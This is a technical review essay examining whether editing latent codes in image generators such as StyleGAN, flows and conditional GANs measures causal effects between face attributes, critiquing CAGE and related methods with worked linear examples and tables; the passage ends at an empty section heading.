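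The second case was Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, altered so that thicker strokes are brighter. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives the equations for thickness T and intensity I:

T = 0.5 + U_T
I = 191 · sigmoid(0.5 · U_I + 2T − 5) + 64

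U_T and U_I are independent noise terms, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When U_I is zero, strokes of thickness 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 have intensities of about 87, 160 and 232, out of a maximum of 255. Setting the thickness therefore changes the intensity, but setting the intensity does not change the thickness.

Bose and colleagues took MintNet, a flow model already trained on ordinary handwritten digits, and trained it further on Morpho-MNIST. The direction score was again positive, so the test correctly found that thickness drives intensity.

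The edited digits are less reassuring. When Bose and colleagues shifted the codes towards thinner strokes, holes appeared in the digits and the background brightened, while the average intensity stayed the same. They consider this expected, because changing the thickness did affect the brightness of some pixels. But under the equations, a thinner digit should be dimmer, and no digit in the set should have a bright background. The test therefore gave the right direction for a model whose edits did not follow the right mechanism, and the pictures look like the artefacts that the second condition is meant to exclude.

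The way the test changes an attribute may be part of the problem. Pawlowski and colleagues compute a counterfactual in three steps: they infer the noise terms behind an image, replace the equation for the variable they want to set, and recompute the rest with the same noise. CAGE has no separate equation to replace, so it changes the latent code, which serves as the noise. Changing the noise while keeping the equations gives a backtracking counterfactual, which can differ from the result of an intervention, where an equation is replaced. For example, a request for a brighter digit may produce a thicker one, since thicker digits are brighter. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, such requests gave nearly the same result as an intervention only when the method heavily weighted preserving thickness.

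Two correct directions are also weak evidence on their own, because guessing would get both right one time in four.

### The run with the order reversed

An autoregressive flow generates each variable from its own noise and the variables before it in the sequence, so the sequence resembles a causal order, with causes first. Bose and colleagues therefore trained the flow on the mixture data twice, once with the inputs in causal order and once in reverse. The direction score was positive both times, so the inferred direction did not change.

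They interpret this to mean that a flow can learn an internal causal order that differs from the true one. On this reading, the order of the inputs doesn't determine what the model learns, and the test correctly detected the same internal direction in both models. The result fits equally well with a less favourable reading, in which the score reflects something both models took from the data, such as the correlation between the attributes. The score would then be the same whatever the model's internal direction.

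Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Autoregressive Flows*, worked out when the order of variables in a flow can count as a causal order. (Ricardo Monti is also an author of CAGE.) Every layer must use the same order, although engineers commonly change it between layers so that all the variables interact. Each variable must also depend on its noise in a simple way:

x_j = e^{s_j} · z_j + t_j

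Here z_j is the variable's own noise, and s_j and t_j depend only on earlier variables. If the flow is flexible enough to match any distribution, it can fit the same data in either order, so we can't tell from a good fit which order is right.

These conditions could support either reading. If the order changed from layer to layer, the order of the inputs had no causal meaning, so there was no reason to expect the score to flip. But if every layer kept the same order, the reversed model produced the effect first and derived the cause from it, and a test that detects the mechanism inside the model should have given the opposite result. Bose and colleagues used ten layers but don't state whether the order stayed fixed.

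They don't list the inputs they reordered either. If these were just the two coordinates of each point, the run is uninformative, because the effect depends on the coordinates' average, which swapping doesn't change. A better check would use two models like the toy generators, built to produce the same data in opposite orders, and see whether the score changes sign. Until such a test succeeds, the correct answer on the mixture data can't count as evidence that CAGE detects a generator's internal structure.

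### Eight pairs of face attributes

For faces, Bose and colleagues used a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and briefly fine-tuned on a tenth of CelebA-HQ. They first measured how accurately a flat boundary in the latent space could identify each attribute. The table gives these accuracies and the direction of influence they inferred for each pair. They call the first attribute gender.

| Pair | Accuracy | Direction inferred |
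|---|---|---|
| Sex, moustache | 90.0%, 79.7% | Sex drives moustache |
| Sex, goatee | 90.0%, 83.2% | Sex drives goatee |
| Sex, blond hair | 90.0%, 84.8% | Sex drives blond hair |
| Sex, rosy cheeks | 90.0%, 72.8% | Sex drives rosy cheeks |
| Sex, baldness | 90.0%, 70.8% | Sex drives baldness |
| Baldness, age | 70.8%, 75.1% | Baldness drives age |
| Pointy nose, brown hair | 64.6%, 65.4% | Pointy nose drives brown hair |
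| Sex, smiling | 90.0%, 79.6% | Independent |

The accuracies would be easier to interpret alongside the share of faces that have each attribute. If half the test faces had a pointy nose, an accuracy of 64.6% would be only 14.6 points better than guessing. Bose and colleagues warn that results for pointy nose and brown hair are less reliable for this reason.

Some of the edited faces support the inferred directions. Pushing a female face strongly towards male also added a moustache, while adding a moustache to a face did not change its apparent sex. Making a male face female also made the hair blonder, but making a man's hair blonder did not make him look female. The goatee result is harder to understand, because Bose and colleagues concluded that sex drives goatees even though they observed no increase in goatees when they changed faces from female to male.

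Bose and colleagues point out that the result for baldness and age contradicts biology. Making a face bald aged it considerably, while making a face older increased baldness to a lesser extent. This pattern, which also appeared with glasses and age, has a simple explanation that doesn't require baldness to cause aging. A generator can make a face look old by adding wrinkles and grey hair without changing the hairline, but if most of the bald people in its training data are old, it has few examples of young bald faces to draw on.

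Smiling and sex are the most interesting pair because the test result differs from the correlation in the data. Bose and colleagues report that 14.2% of males and 32.8% of females smile in CelebA-HQ, compared with 10.0% and 36.0% in the generated faces. If these percentages are shares of all pictures rather than of each sex, the real gap is narrower in a collection with more women than men. Yet making faces smile did not change their apparent sex, and changing their apparent sex did not change whether they smiled. This agrees with Shen and colleagues, who found almost no overlap between the directions for smiling and sex in a different generator. However, the finding covers only the average effect, so making faces smile could still make some look more female and others more male.

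Bose and colleagues also measured the distance between the codes of faces that already had an attribute and the codes they had shifted to have it. They took a large distance as a sign that the test goes beyond correlation, but shifting the codes can itself create such a distance. In another comparison, they applied three established methods for inferring causal direction to the classifiers' probabilities. The three methods rarely agreed with each other because, according to Bose and colleagues, they make different assumptions. The true causal directions for faces aren't known, so this disagreement doesn't show that CAGE's directions are right.

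### What 66.7% and 83.3% count

Bose and colleagues also asked people whether edits in two settings looked more realistic when they followed the inferred direction.

In the first, both edits start from the same face. For example, a man without a moustache becomes either a woman without a moustache or a man with one. Bose and colleagues expected the result to look better when the edit changes the cause, sex, because its effects can change along with it. In the second, both edits aim for the same combination, such as a man without a moustache. One edit changes the sex of a woman, and the other removes a man's moustache. Here they expected the result to look better when the edit changes the effect, the moustache.

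For each pair of attributes and each setting, three people rated each of 100 pairs of images, giving 300 votes. The table shows how many votes went to the edit that changed the cause.

| Pair | Same starting face | Same target |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, moustache | 231 | 51 |
| Sex, baldness | 156 | 138 |
| Sex, goatee | 254 | 91 |
| Baldness, age | 281 | 56 |
| Sex, rosy cheeks | 183 | 97 |
| Sex, blond hair | 157 | 126 |

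All twelve counts fall on the expected side of 150. Across the six pairs, the edit that Bose and colleagues expected to win received an average of 70.1% of the votes in the first setting and 68.9% in the second. They summarise the counts as "average improvements of 66.7% and 83.3%", but these percentages are not averages of the votes.

The percentages match the share of pairs with a statistically significant result, so they almost certainly report that share and not how much better the images looked. If raters chose at random, the count would usually be within 9 of 150. Bose and colleagues used a 5% significance level with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are several comparisons. With six comparisons, a count has to be at least 24 away from 150 to be significant. Four of the six pairs pass in the first setting (66.7%) and five pass in the second (83.3%).

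The second figure is also fragile. Blond hair, with 126 votes, passes by the smallest possible margin, and only four of the six pairs would pass after correcting for all twelve comparisons. Three people voted on the same images, so their votes are not fully independent. In the extreme case where the three always agreed, the 300 votes would be no more informative than 100, and only three pairs would pass in the first setting and four in the second.

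The votes show that the inferred direction helps predict which edits people prefer, but they are weaker evidence that the direction is causal. In the moustache example, people preferred changing a man without a moustache into a woman over adding a moustache, and removing a moustache over changing a woman into a man. Both preferred edits also avoid adding a rare feature, and generators may simply be better at producing common combinations, and at removing an unusual feature than at adding one. Five of the six pairs also have sex as the supposed cause, so only one pair, baldness and age, tests the idea without it.

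### A third attribute behind both

CAGE has no outcome for two attributes with a common cause. If a third attribute affected both a pointy nose and brown hair, editing either might change the third attribute and, through it, the other. Both GATEs could then be larger than chance, and the direction score would indicate that one attribute drives the other even though neither does.

Rezvan, Gille and colleagues (2026), in *Causality–Δ*, looked for a common cause in a flow model trained on CelebA. They used causal-discovery software on CelebA's labels to choose a case, and it suggested heavy make-up as a common cause of two other labels, pointy nose and rosy cheeks. Instead of shifting codes along a direction for one attribute, they nudged the starting noise x₀ a tiny distance ε in a random direction z and measured the change in every attribute:

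Δy = [C(f(x₀ + εz)) − C(f(x₀))] / ε

Here f is the flow model and C gives the classifier's logits. For each pair of attributes, the method multiplies the two changes, averages the product over many faces and nudges, and scales the result to give a correlation. The product is the same whichever attribute comes first, so the method can detect a link between two attributes but can't show which one drives the other.

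The correlation between pointy nose and rosy cheeks was 0.40 in CelebA's labels and 0.16 when measured by this method on 10,000 generated faces. Rezvan and colleagues then kept only about 1,700 faces on which small nudges hardly changed the make-up score. The correlation fell to 0.04, as expected if make-up drives the other two attributes.

Rezvan and colleagues stress that this is not an intervention, because they selected faces with a stable make-up score rather than setting the make-up themselves. The cut-off for "stable" was a rule of thumb, and they didn't test how much the result depends on it. The nudges may also have had little effect on any attribute of these faces, which would make the remaining correlation hard to measure. They propose a further check with a collider, an attribute that two others both influence. Selecting on a collider should strengthen the correlation between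 its causes, so if the method weakened that correlation too, it would not be detecting causal structure.

Rezvan and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian mixtures show why a nudge may fail to hold a common cause fixed. In a mixture, the common cause is the cluster a point belongs to, which affects both of its coordinates. They compared the effect of a nudge when the cluster stays fixed with its effect when the nudge can also change which cluster is likely. The average difference was below 0.001 near the end of the flow, where the clusters are well separated, and 0.300 halfway through, where the clusters overlap.

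For a pair such as pointy nose and brown hair, a tester could measure possible common causes, including sex and make-up, after every shift. If one of them also changes, the tester can subtract its direction from the edit, as Shen and colleagues did for age and sex, and recompute both GATEs.

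## Does moving a latent code measure a cause or a correlation?

Subtracting one attribute's direction from another's can make a large measured effect disappear without changing the generator. This raises doubts about whether the measurement before or after the subtraction reflects a cause. A generator simple enough to solve by hand shows the source of the problem.

### Two attributes in a linear generator

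Suppose a latent code z is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and two attributes of the face are weighted sums of that code:

a = u · z
b = v · z

Here u and v have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. We can think of a as the strength of glasses and b as apparent age. Over random faces, each attribute has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is u · v = 0.6. Faces that happen to have a = 2 therefore have an average b of 1.2.

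We can also edit faces instead of selecting them. Changing z to z + 2u raises a by 2 and b by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, as the correlation predicts. Changing z to z + 2v instead raises b by 2 and a by 1.2.

The average code of faces with a = 2 is 2u, and the average code of faces with a = 0 is zero. Adding 2u therefore moves a face by the average difference between faces that already have the attribute and faces that don't. So although the tester sets the code directly, the change in b matches the difference the tester would find by selecting faces with a = 2 and comparing them with faces with a = 0.

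Other edits raise a by the same amount and do something else to b:

| Added to z | Change in a | Change in b | Length of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2u | 2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.25u + 1.25v | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3.125u − 1.875v | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4.06u − 3.44v | 2 | −1 | 3.4 |

The third row is the projected direction, u − 0.6v, scaled up until a rises by 2. The shift along u is the shortest of the four, but that does not make it do(a). The direction the tester chooses determines whether adding glasses makes the face older, leaves its age unchanged or makes it younger.

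A causal story would settle the choice. If a drives b through the recipe b = 0.6a + 0.8e, with e an independent noise term, then raising a while e stays fixed means moving along u. Raising b without touching its cause means moving along v − 0.6u. Other stories call for other edits:

| Story | Edit for a | Effect on b of raising a by 2 | Edit for b | Effect on a of raising b by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
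| a drives b | u | 1.2 | v − 0.6u | 0 |
| b drives a | u − 0.6v | 0 | v | 1.2 |
| A third variable drives both | u − 0.6v | 0 | v − 0.6u | 0 |

The standard procedure moves along u to change a and along v to change b. None of the rows contains this pair, which combines the edit for a from the first story with the edit for b from the second. The pair gives an effect of 1.2 in both directions, as if each attribute caused the other.

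### How closely real generators fit

*InterFaceGAN* derives the same link between geometry and correlation for any number of attributes. If the scores are linear in the code, their covariance matrix is

Σ = Λ NᵀN Λ,

where the columns of N are the attribute directions and Λ holds the scale factor λ for each attribute. Dividing by the standard deviations removes Λ and leaves NᵀN, the table of cosines. Cosines and correlations must then be equal.

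In the generator that Shen and colleagues tested on CelebA-HQ faces, the cosines between edit directions nearly matched the correlations between attributes. The largest gap among the ten pairs of attributes was for age and sex, with a cosine of 0.49 and a correlation across generated faces of 0.42. Shen and colleagues reasonably take this agreement as a sign that their method identifies the generator's attributes accurately. But it also means that a tester could have learned little more from the geometry of the edits than from scoring random faces and computing a correlation.

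In StyleGAN's W space, however, the cosines were close to zero although the attributes were still correlated in the photographs. *InterFaceGAN* suggests that this happened because the numbers in W do not follow a Gaussian distribution and because a flat boundary may fit them poorly.

Different methods also find different directions for the same attribute. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) compared several methods in one StyleGAN2, using 1,000 codes and 41 steps along each direction. The "gender" directions from GANSpace and SeFa, neither of which needs labels, were also correlated with age and race. The paper's own direction correlated more strongly with gender. These correlations are between the step number and each attribute's score, so a small, steady drift can score as high as a large change. Even so, two testers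 using different methods on the same generator could report different side effects of changing sex.

### A direction score without a direction

Bose and colleagues' test, CAGE, depends on the difference between the first attribute's effect on the second and the second's effect on the first. In the linear generator, the two effects are equal if the tester measures both attributes in the same units. But when CAGE reads attributes from the code, the units come from the classifiers.

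Take two attributes whose directions h₁ and h₂ have a cosine of 0.5. Let the classifiers give the probabilities

P(m₁) = σ(2 h₁ · z)
P(m₂) = σ(4 h₂ · z),

where σ is the sigmoid. The weights have norms (lengths) of 2 and 4, so the second classifier responds more steeply. Start from a code at the origin, where both probabilities are 0.5, and move it 1 unit each way along each direction:

effect of m₁ on m₂ = σ(2) − σ(−2) = 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76
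effect of m₂ on m₁ = σ(1) − σ(−1) = 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46

The direction score is 0.30, so a tester would conclude that m₁ drives m₂. If the norms were swapped, the tester would conclude the reverse, although the angle between the directions would be the same. Averaging over random codes shrinks the two effects to about 0.35 and 0.30 without changing the sign.

A classifier's norm depends on how well the code predicts the label and on how heavily the fitting procedure penalises large weights. Neither has anything to do with causal order. The tester can remove the norms by measuring each change in logits and dividing by that logit's standard deviation, as Attribute Dependency does. Both effects then equal 1 and the score is zero. The score would be zero for every pair of attributes, because h₁ · h₂ = h₂ · h₁. With linear classifiers and Gaussian codes, any causal direction inferred from this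 version of CAGE must therefore come from the classifiers' slopes and intercepts.

### Curved generators and classifiers that read pictures

Bose and colleagues also allow classifiers that score the generated picture. The measurement then depends on the generator, which in practice is far from linear. This can produce a genuine asymmetry, but less easily than one might expect.

Let A(z) and B(z) be the scores that two classifiers give to the picture made from code z. Each has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest from that particular face. If a tester makes a tiny move along A's gradient, the change in B for each unit of change in A is

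∇A · ∇B / |∇A|².

For the reverse edit, it is ∇A · ∇B / |∇B|². The numerators are the same, so for small edits of this kind the only possible asymmetry is again in scale, no matter how curved the generator is.

Larger edits can escape this, and so can edits along a fixed direction that is not the steepest one for that face. For example, Shen and colleagues' age direction in StyleGAN's W space added glasses to faces even though it was at right angles to the glasses direction. A classifier applied to the latent codes would show no effect of either edit on the other attribute, but one applied to the images would detect the new glasses. If moving along the glasses direction did not change age, the asymmetry would be a real property of the generator, but only for those two directions and not for every way of making a face older.

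Even when it is measured on pictures, the score can differ between directions just because one attribute is rarer. Suppose the cosine between glasses and old age is 0.38 in a linear generator, 31% of faces are old and 5% have glasses. Moving every code 2 units towards glasses raises the share of old faces from 31% to 60%, an increase of 29 percentage points. Moving every code 2 units towards old age raises the share with glasses from 5% to 19%, an increase of only 14 points, although the cosine is the same both ways. The second effect is smaller because few faces are close to the threshold for a rare attribute, so the move changes fewer labels.

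Glasses were rare in the faces that *InterFaceGAN* studied, which may partly explain the asymmetry it found between glasses and age. The paper reports the same asymmetry between glasses and sex, which rarity would also produce.

Neither artefact explains all of CAGE's results. If more accurate classifiers are also steeper, steepness should make sex look like an effect, because its classifier was the most accurate at 90%. Rarity should make moustaches look like a cause. CAGE instead reported that sex drives moustaches, so something else in the generator or the edits must have outweighed both artefacts. The two artefacts do predict CAGE's result that baldness drives age, which contradicts biology, because baldness is the rarer attribute and its classifier was the less accurate one.

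### The distance between two clouds of codes

To check that CAGE measures more than correlation, Bose and colleagues compared the codes of faces that already had an attribute with codes shifted to have it. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that, with suitable settings, is zero only when they are identical. The MMD was large in every case.

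The linear generator shows why this does not help. Faces with a > 0 have codes whose components along u form the positive half of a bell curve, with an average of 0.80. Adding 2u to random codes gives a whole bell curve centred on 2. The two sets of codes have the same distribution in every direction at right angles to u. The distance between them therefore reflects the step size and the difference in shape between half a bell curve and a whole one, so no step size would bring it to zero.

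This calculation does not use the second attribute, b. The MMD for a would be the same whether the cosine between a and b were 0, 0.6 or 0.99, so it cannot show whether a change in b is causal.

A small MMD would not be a bad sign either, because a proper intervention can produce one. In the thousand invented faces, if age causes glasses, 60% of old people wear glasses, and 60% of everyone would if everyone were old. When a cause has no causes of its own, setting it gives the same result as selecting on it. In the linear generator, a tester could replace each face's a with a random draw from the positive half of the bell curve and leave the rest of the code alone. If a causes b, this is a proper intervention, and its MMD is exactly zero.

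Comparing the change in the second attribute with the change that the correlation predicts would be more informative. Sex and smiling were correlated in the generated faces, but CAGE found them independent. This couldn't happen with a linear generator and Gaussian codes, because zero overlap would mean zero correlation. Either the generator's curvature matters for this pair, or the classifier that labelled the pictures and the one that read the codes measured somewhat different things.

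### Same photographs, different answers

One might hope to find the right edit by studying the training data more closely. The thousand invented faces showed how that can fail for two variables, and the general reason is that any joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

The first form describes a process that generates a and then b, and the second describes one that generates b and then a. In the Gaussian case, the two equations are b = 0.6a + 0.8e and a = 0.6b + 0.8e′, and they produce the same distribution of points. Some statistical methods infer a direction, but Bose and colleagues note that they need potentially restrictive assumptions, such as linear effects or additive noise. If those assumptions are wrong, the inferred direction may be wrong too.

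Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, extended this to pictures. They proved that images and their labels almost never determine how a given image would look if one attribute had been different. In their main example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. The task is to show a young man without grey hair as he would look if he were old. Three models of hair colour fit the data equally well:

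| How hair colour arises | Chance that he turns grey |
|---|---|
| Age matters, and being grey when young says nothing about being grey when old | 40% |
| Age matters, and anyone grey when young is also grey when old | 25% |
| Hair depends on whatever made the person old or young, and not on age itself | 0% |

The first two models share a causal diagram, with an arrow from age to hair and no confounder between them. The diagram determines the average effect, but not the effect on an individual. Making everyone old instead of young would raise the share with grey hair from 20% to 40%. Of every 100 people, 80 are not grey when young, and between 20 and 40 of those would be grey when old. The chance that this man would be grey when old could therefore be anything from 25% to 50%.

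Unlabelled attributes let even more causal models fit the same data. Pan and Bareinboim describe two models in which half the people smile at every age. In the first, ageing has no effect on smiling. In the second, making a person older turns every smile into a straight face and every straight face into a smile. Both models produce the same dataset, and the average effect of age on smiling is zero in both. A tester who looked only at averages would miss that expressions change in every pair of images under the second model.

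They respond by setting a weaker goal. The user lists the attributes that matter and supplies a causal diagram, and a new model produces edits whose effects on those attributes stay within the range that the data and the diagram allow. This method builds a new editor rather than testing an existing one.

The theorem is about the process behind the photographs, whereas CAGE makes claims only about the generator. A tester can find out how the generator responds to a given shift by trying it. But it remains unclear which shift should count as do(glasses), and even the linear generator, which we know completely, has several candidates.

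### Directions from skewed labels

A tester can also introduce a link between attributes while fitting the direction. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) computed each attribute's direction by subtracting the average code of faces without the attribute from that of faces with it, and warned of problems with pairs such as heavy make-up and lipstick.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for classifiers in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*. In their model, one block of the code carries the target attribute, such as smiling, and a separate block carries a second attribute, such as sex. A perfect edit would change only the first block. The two attributes match (both present or both absent) in a fraction β of the labelled faces, and the tester fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large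 weights.

The proof looks at a classifier that ignores the second block. If w is its weight on the first block and x is that block's content, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on the second block is

(1 − 2β) · E[1 / (1 + e^{wx})].

The average is always positive, so the slope is negative whenever β is above one half. Giving the second block some weight then lowers the loss, so the fitted direction includes the second attribute. Only a balanced sample, with β equal to one half, avoids this.

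Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the problem on 20,000 artificial codes with 100 numbers in each block. The middle columns below show the weight on the second block divided by the weight on the first. The last column shows the same ratio for a direction made by subtracting averages. In their model, that ratio equals 2β − 1.

| Matching to non-matching faces | Weak penalty (λ = 1) | Strong penalty (λ = 10,000) | Subtracting averages |
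|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 14 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

With a 9-to-1 sample and a strong penalty on the logistic regression, changing the target by one unit also changes the second attribute by a quarter of a unit. A tester would attribute this to the generator, although the two attributes occupy separate parts of its latent code. Subtracting averages is much worse, and logistic regression approaches the same result as the penalty grows.

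Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect on real faces. They built a sample from CelebA in which 75% of the smiling faces were young women and 75% of the unsmiling faces were older men. Moving codes along the smile direction fitted to this sample also changed sex and age, more visibly when the penalty was stronger. To isolate the unwanted attributes, they fitted two smile directions with different penalties and subtracted one from the other in the proportion that left smiling unchanged. Editing along the remaining direction changed sex and age. A tester can use this method to see what other attributes a direction contains without labels for those attributes. However, they had also trained their generator on the skewed sample, so the pictures alone don't show how much of the link came from the generator and how much from the fitting.

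The problem applies to CAGE, which fits its directions to labelled photographs from the generator's training distribution, with all the correlations they contain. Balancing the labels as a precaution also changes what the tester measures. In the linear generator, subtracting averages over random faces gives a direction along u, which raises b. If the tester first chooses faces so that a and b are unrelated, the same subtraction gives u − 0.6v, which leaves b unchanged. Balancing the sample has the same effect here as projecting the direction, so it is still unclear which edit is the intervention.

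### Random nudges

Rezvan and colleagues make small random changes to a flow model's starting noise, without using fitted directions. From these changes they estimate the effect of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output responds to each input.

In the linear generator, a nudge x changes a by u · x and b by v · x. Over random nudges, the correlation between these changes is u · v = 0.6, the same as the correlation between the attributes across faces. Rezvan and colleagues likewise list the same Jacobian under intervention and under observation for a linear map, or for a flow that produces a single Gaussian. In their theory, the two Jacobians differ only for more complicated distributions, such as mixtures of several clusters.

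Their check on real images also concerns correlation. For two neighbouring pixels in pictures of the handwritten digit 5, the method gave a correlation of 0.87, against 0.88 in the dataset. The two agreed much less for pointy nose and rosy cheeks in CelebA, where the method gave 0.16 and the dataset 0.40. They expect more samples to narrow this gap, but 10,000 faces would normally leave a sampling error of only about 0.01. The gap more likely arises because the two figures measure different things. The method's figure describes how tiny changes within one face go together in the logits of a classifier applied to 64×64 pictures, while the dataset's describes how yes-or-no labels go together across different people.

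The linear generator has no equivalent of their make-up filter, which lowered the correlation to 0.04, because there every face responds to a nudge in the same way. The closest counterpart is to keep every face but use only nudges that leave make-up, c, unchanged. The correlation between a and b then becomes the partial correlation

(r_ab − r_ac · r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)),

where r_ab is the ordinary correlation between a and b, and likewise for the other pairs. If make-up has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, three causal structures give these results:

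| Structure | Correlation of a and b | With c held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| c drives both a and b | 0.36 | 0 |
| a drives c, and c drives b | 0.36 | 0 |
| a and b both drive c | 0 | −0.56 |

The first two rows are identical, so a correlation that vanishes does not establish a common cause. Rezvan and colleagues acknowledge that a purely associational account would predict the same drop in correlation. The third row is a collider, which they have not yet tested. A generator built with a known collider would make that test demanding, because the filter would have to produce a clear negative correlation between two previously uncorrelated attributes. A filter that merely selects faces that change little would be unlikely to do that.

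## What does setting an input attribute such as sex reveal?

A tester working with a latent code has to choose among several shifts that could each count as adding glasses. If the model takes attributes as inputs, the tester avoids this ambiguity by flipping a single input.

A conditional generator turns random noise z and a label y into an image G(z, y). If the label is hair colour, G(z, blond) and G(z, not blond) are a counterfactual pair. Both use the same noise, so any difference between them must come from the label. With a diffusion model, the tester has to fix the starting noise and sample deterministically. An image translator starts from a photograph, so the tester keeps the photograph the same and changes the target attribute.

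Averages are just as simple. The tester draws z without regard to the label, so no confounder can influence both. If a(x) is 1 for a male face and 0 for a female one, then

E[a(G(z, blond)) − a(G(z, not blond))] = P(male given blond) − P(male given not blond),

where both probabilities describe the model's output. For this model, setting the label and selecting on it give the same answer. Counting generated faces therefore measures a real causal effect, but it is the effect of the label on the picture. The model learned what the label means from photographs in which hair colour and sex went together.

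### A correlated label becomes a cause

Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation*, call this problem spurious causality. A user who switches the label to blond gets a woman nearly every time, even though hair colour doesn't determine sex. They worry that users will mistake this link for a fact about people.

They trained BigGAN, a conditional GAN, on 162,770 CelebA faces, once with blond hair as the label and once with lipstick. The table compares how often attributes that are rare under each label appeared in the photographs and in the generated faces. The same kind of classifier produced all the figures. (By CelebA's own labels, 5.72% of blond people are male.)

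| Label | Rare attribute | Photographs | Generated faces | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | Male | 5.85% | 3.97% | 6.13% |
| Blond | Glasses | 1.85% | 0.88% | 1.90% |
| Blond | No lipstick | 17.61% | 11.04% | 16.34% |
| Lipstick | Male | 0.80% | 0.28% | 0.33% |
| Lipstick | Glasses | 1.21% | 0.76% | 1.02% |
| Lipstick | Hat | 1.87% | 1.04% | 1.53% |

Even a generator that copied the data perfectly would have made the label a cause. This one also exaggerated the correlations in the data, producing about a third fewer blond men than the photographs contain and about half as many blond people with glasses. The exaggeration was much greater for a set of red and green handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below 5. In the data, 20% of digits had the less common colour for their label, compared with 0.16% of the generated digits.

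The shares also set a minimum for how many individual faces must change sex when the label changes. If 48% of the model's non-blond faces were male (an invented figure), changing the label to blond would have to turn at least 44 of every 100 faces from male to female, since only 4 could still be male afterwards.

### Discarding some of the pictures

Nam and colleagues' remedy has two parts. During training, they use a separate classifier that predicts hair colour. It does worse on blond men than on blond women, so they reward the generator for blond faces that this classifier gets wrong. After training, they apply corrective sampling, which discards some of the generated faces so that the rest match a chosen distribution. They keep an image x with a probability proportional to

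p_data(x) / p_gen(x) = D(x) / (1 − D(x)),

where D(x) is the probability, according to the network that classifies images as real or generated, that x is a real photograph. If sex were the only thing that differed, the sampler would keep every blond man and about two-thirds of the blond women. That would raise the share of men from 3.97% to 5.85%.

Corrective sampling alone raised it to 5.02%, the change to training alone raised it to 6.02%, and the two together raised it to the 6.13% in the table. The method raised the share of men wearing lipstick only slightly, from 0.28% to 0.33%.

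A generator that matched the data perfectly would still make about 94% of blond faces female, so the hair-colour label would still affect the sex of the faces it generates. With 4,000 faces labelled for sex, Nam and colleagues could instead aim for an even split among blond faces. Corrective sampling alone produced 38.49% men, and both parts of the method together produced 47.11%. This is almost exactly on target, because the classifier measured 47.15% men in a reference set that was half men. But hair colour would still affect sex on average unless half of the non-blond faces were also male.

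Corrective sampling also leaves the generator unchanged. If a tester keeps any z fixed and flips the label, the face changes exactly as it did before. Users see blond men more often, but only the change to training can affect the counterfactual pairs.

Later conditional models have the same problem. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that conditional diffusion methods learn the joint distribution of condition and image, so spurious correlations in the training data bias their output. Its method fine-tunes a correction to a pretrained model instead of training a new model for every target distribution.

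### Using a pretrained generator as part of a causal model

The tests so far examine the generator on its own. *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference* (Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2024) makes pretrained generators part of a larger causal model. The user supplies a causal diagram, and the method assigns each variable a neural network that takes the variable's direct causes as inputs. If two variables have a hidden common cause, their networks receive the same random noise. The method determines which networks it must train together. A pretrained generator can replace a network that produces images.

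Rahman and Kocaoglu used InterFaceGAN to improve a classifier that detects glasses. Because glasses are more common on men in CelebA-HQ, a classifier trained on a sample of that dataset found glasses on only 81% of the women who wore them. Rahman and Kocaoglu generated 10,000 faces with sex set independently of glasses and added them to the training data. The retrained classifier found glasses on 90.1% of the women who wore them.

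This approach relies on the generator to draw glasses without changing anything else, although Shen and colleagues had found that InterFaceGAN's glasses direction also affected age and sex. Rahman and Kocaoglu noticed that the sunglasses in the generated faces were less varied than those in the photographs. A classifier trained on the generated faces alone was only 67% accurate on people with glasses.

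Rahman and colleagues turned this arrangement around by making the pretrained generator the thing under test. Their algorithm, ID-GEN, takes a causal diagram and a question such as P(y under do(x)). It breaks the question into conditional distributions that ordinary data can supply, trains a conditional model for each, and connects the models so that they produce samples of the answer. They proved that this works for every causal question that the diagram and data can answer, on four conditions:

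- The diagram is known.
- Each hidden confounder affects only two variables.
- Every combination of values has some chance of occurring.
- Each model has learned its distribution correctly.

### Coloured digits with a known answer

To check the algorithm, Rahman and colleagues built a dataset from handwritten digits. In this dataset, a coloured digit determines a short summary of its value and colour, the summary determines a second digit, and the second digit determines the value of a third. A hidden colour variable affects the first and third digits, and a hidden thickness variable affects the first and second. If someone sets the second digit to a red 3, the third should also be a 3, but each of six colours should be equally likely.

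An ordinary conditional diffusion model drew the third digit in green 45% of the time and in magenta 2% of the time, because red second digits usually occur with certain colours of third digit. With ID-GEN, the shares of the six colours ranged from 11% to 24%. Rahman and colleagues report a total variation distance from the correct distribution of 0.25 for ID-GEN, 0.54 for the ordinary model and 0.58 for a causal diffusion model that ignores hidden confounders. They sum the six absolute differences, whereas the usual definition halves that sum, which gives 0.125, 0.27 and 0.29 and the same ranking.

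The result supports using ID-GEN to estimate causal effects from confounded data when the causal diagram is correct. It doesn't validate the test of face translators, which uses a ready-made image model and has no known correct answer to check against.

### Averaging over source photographs

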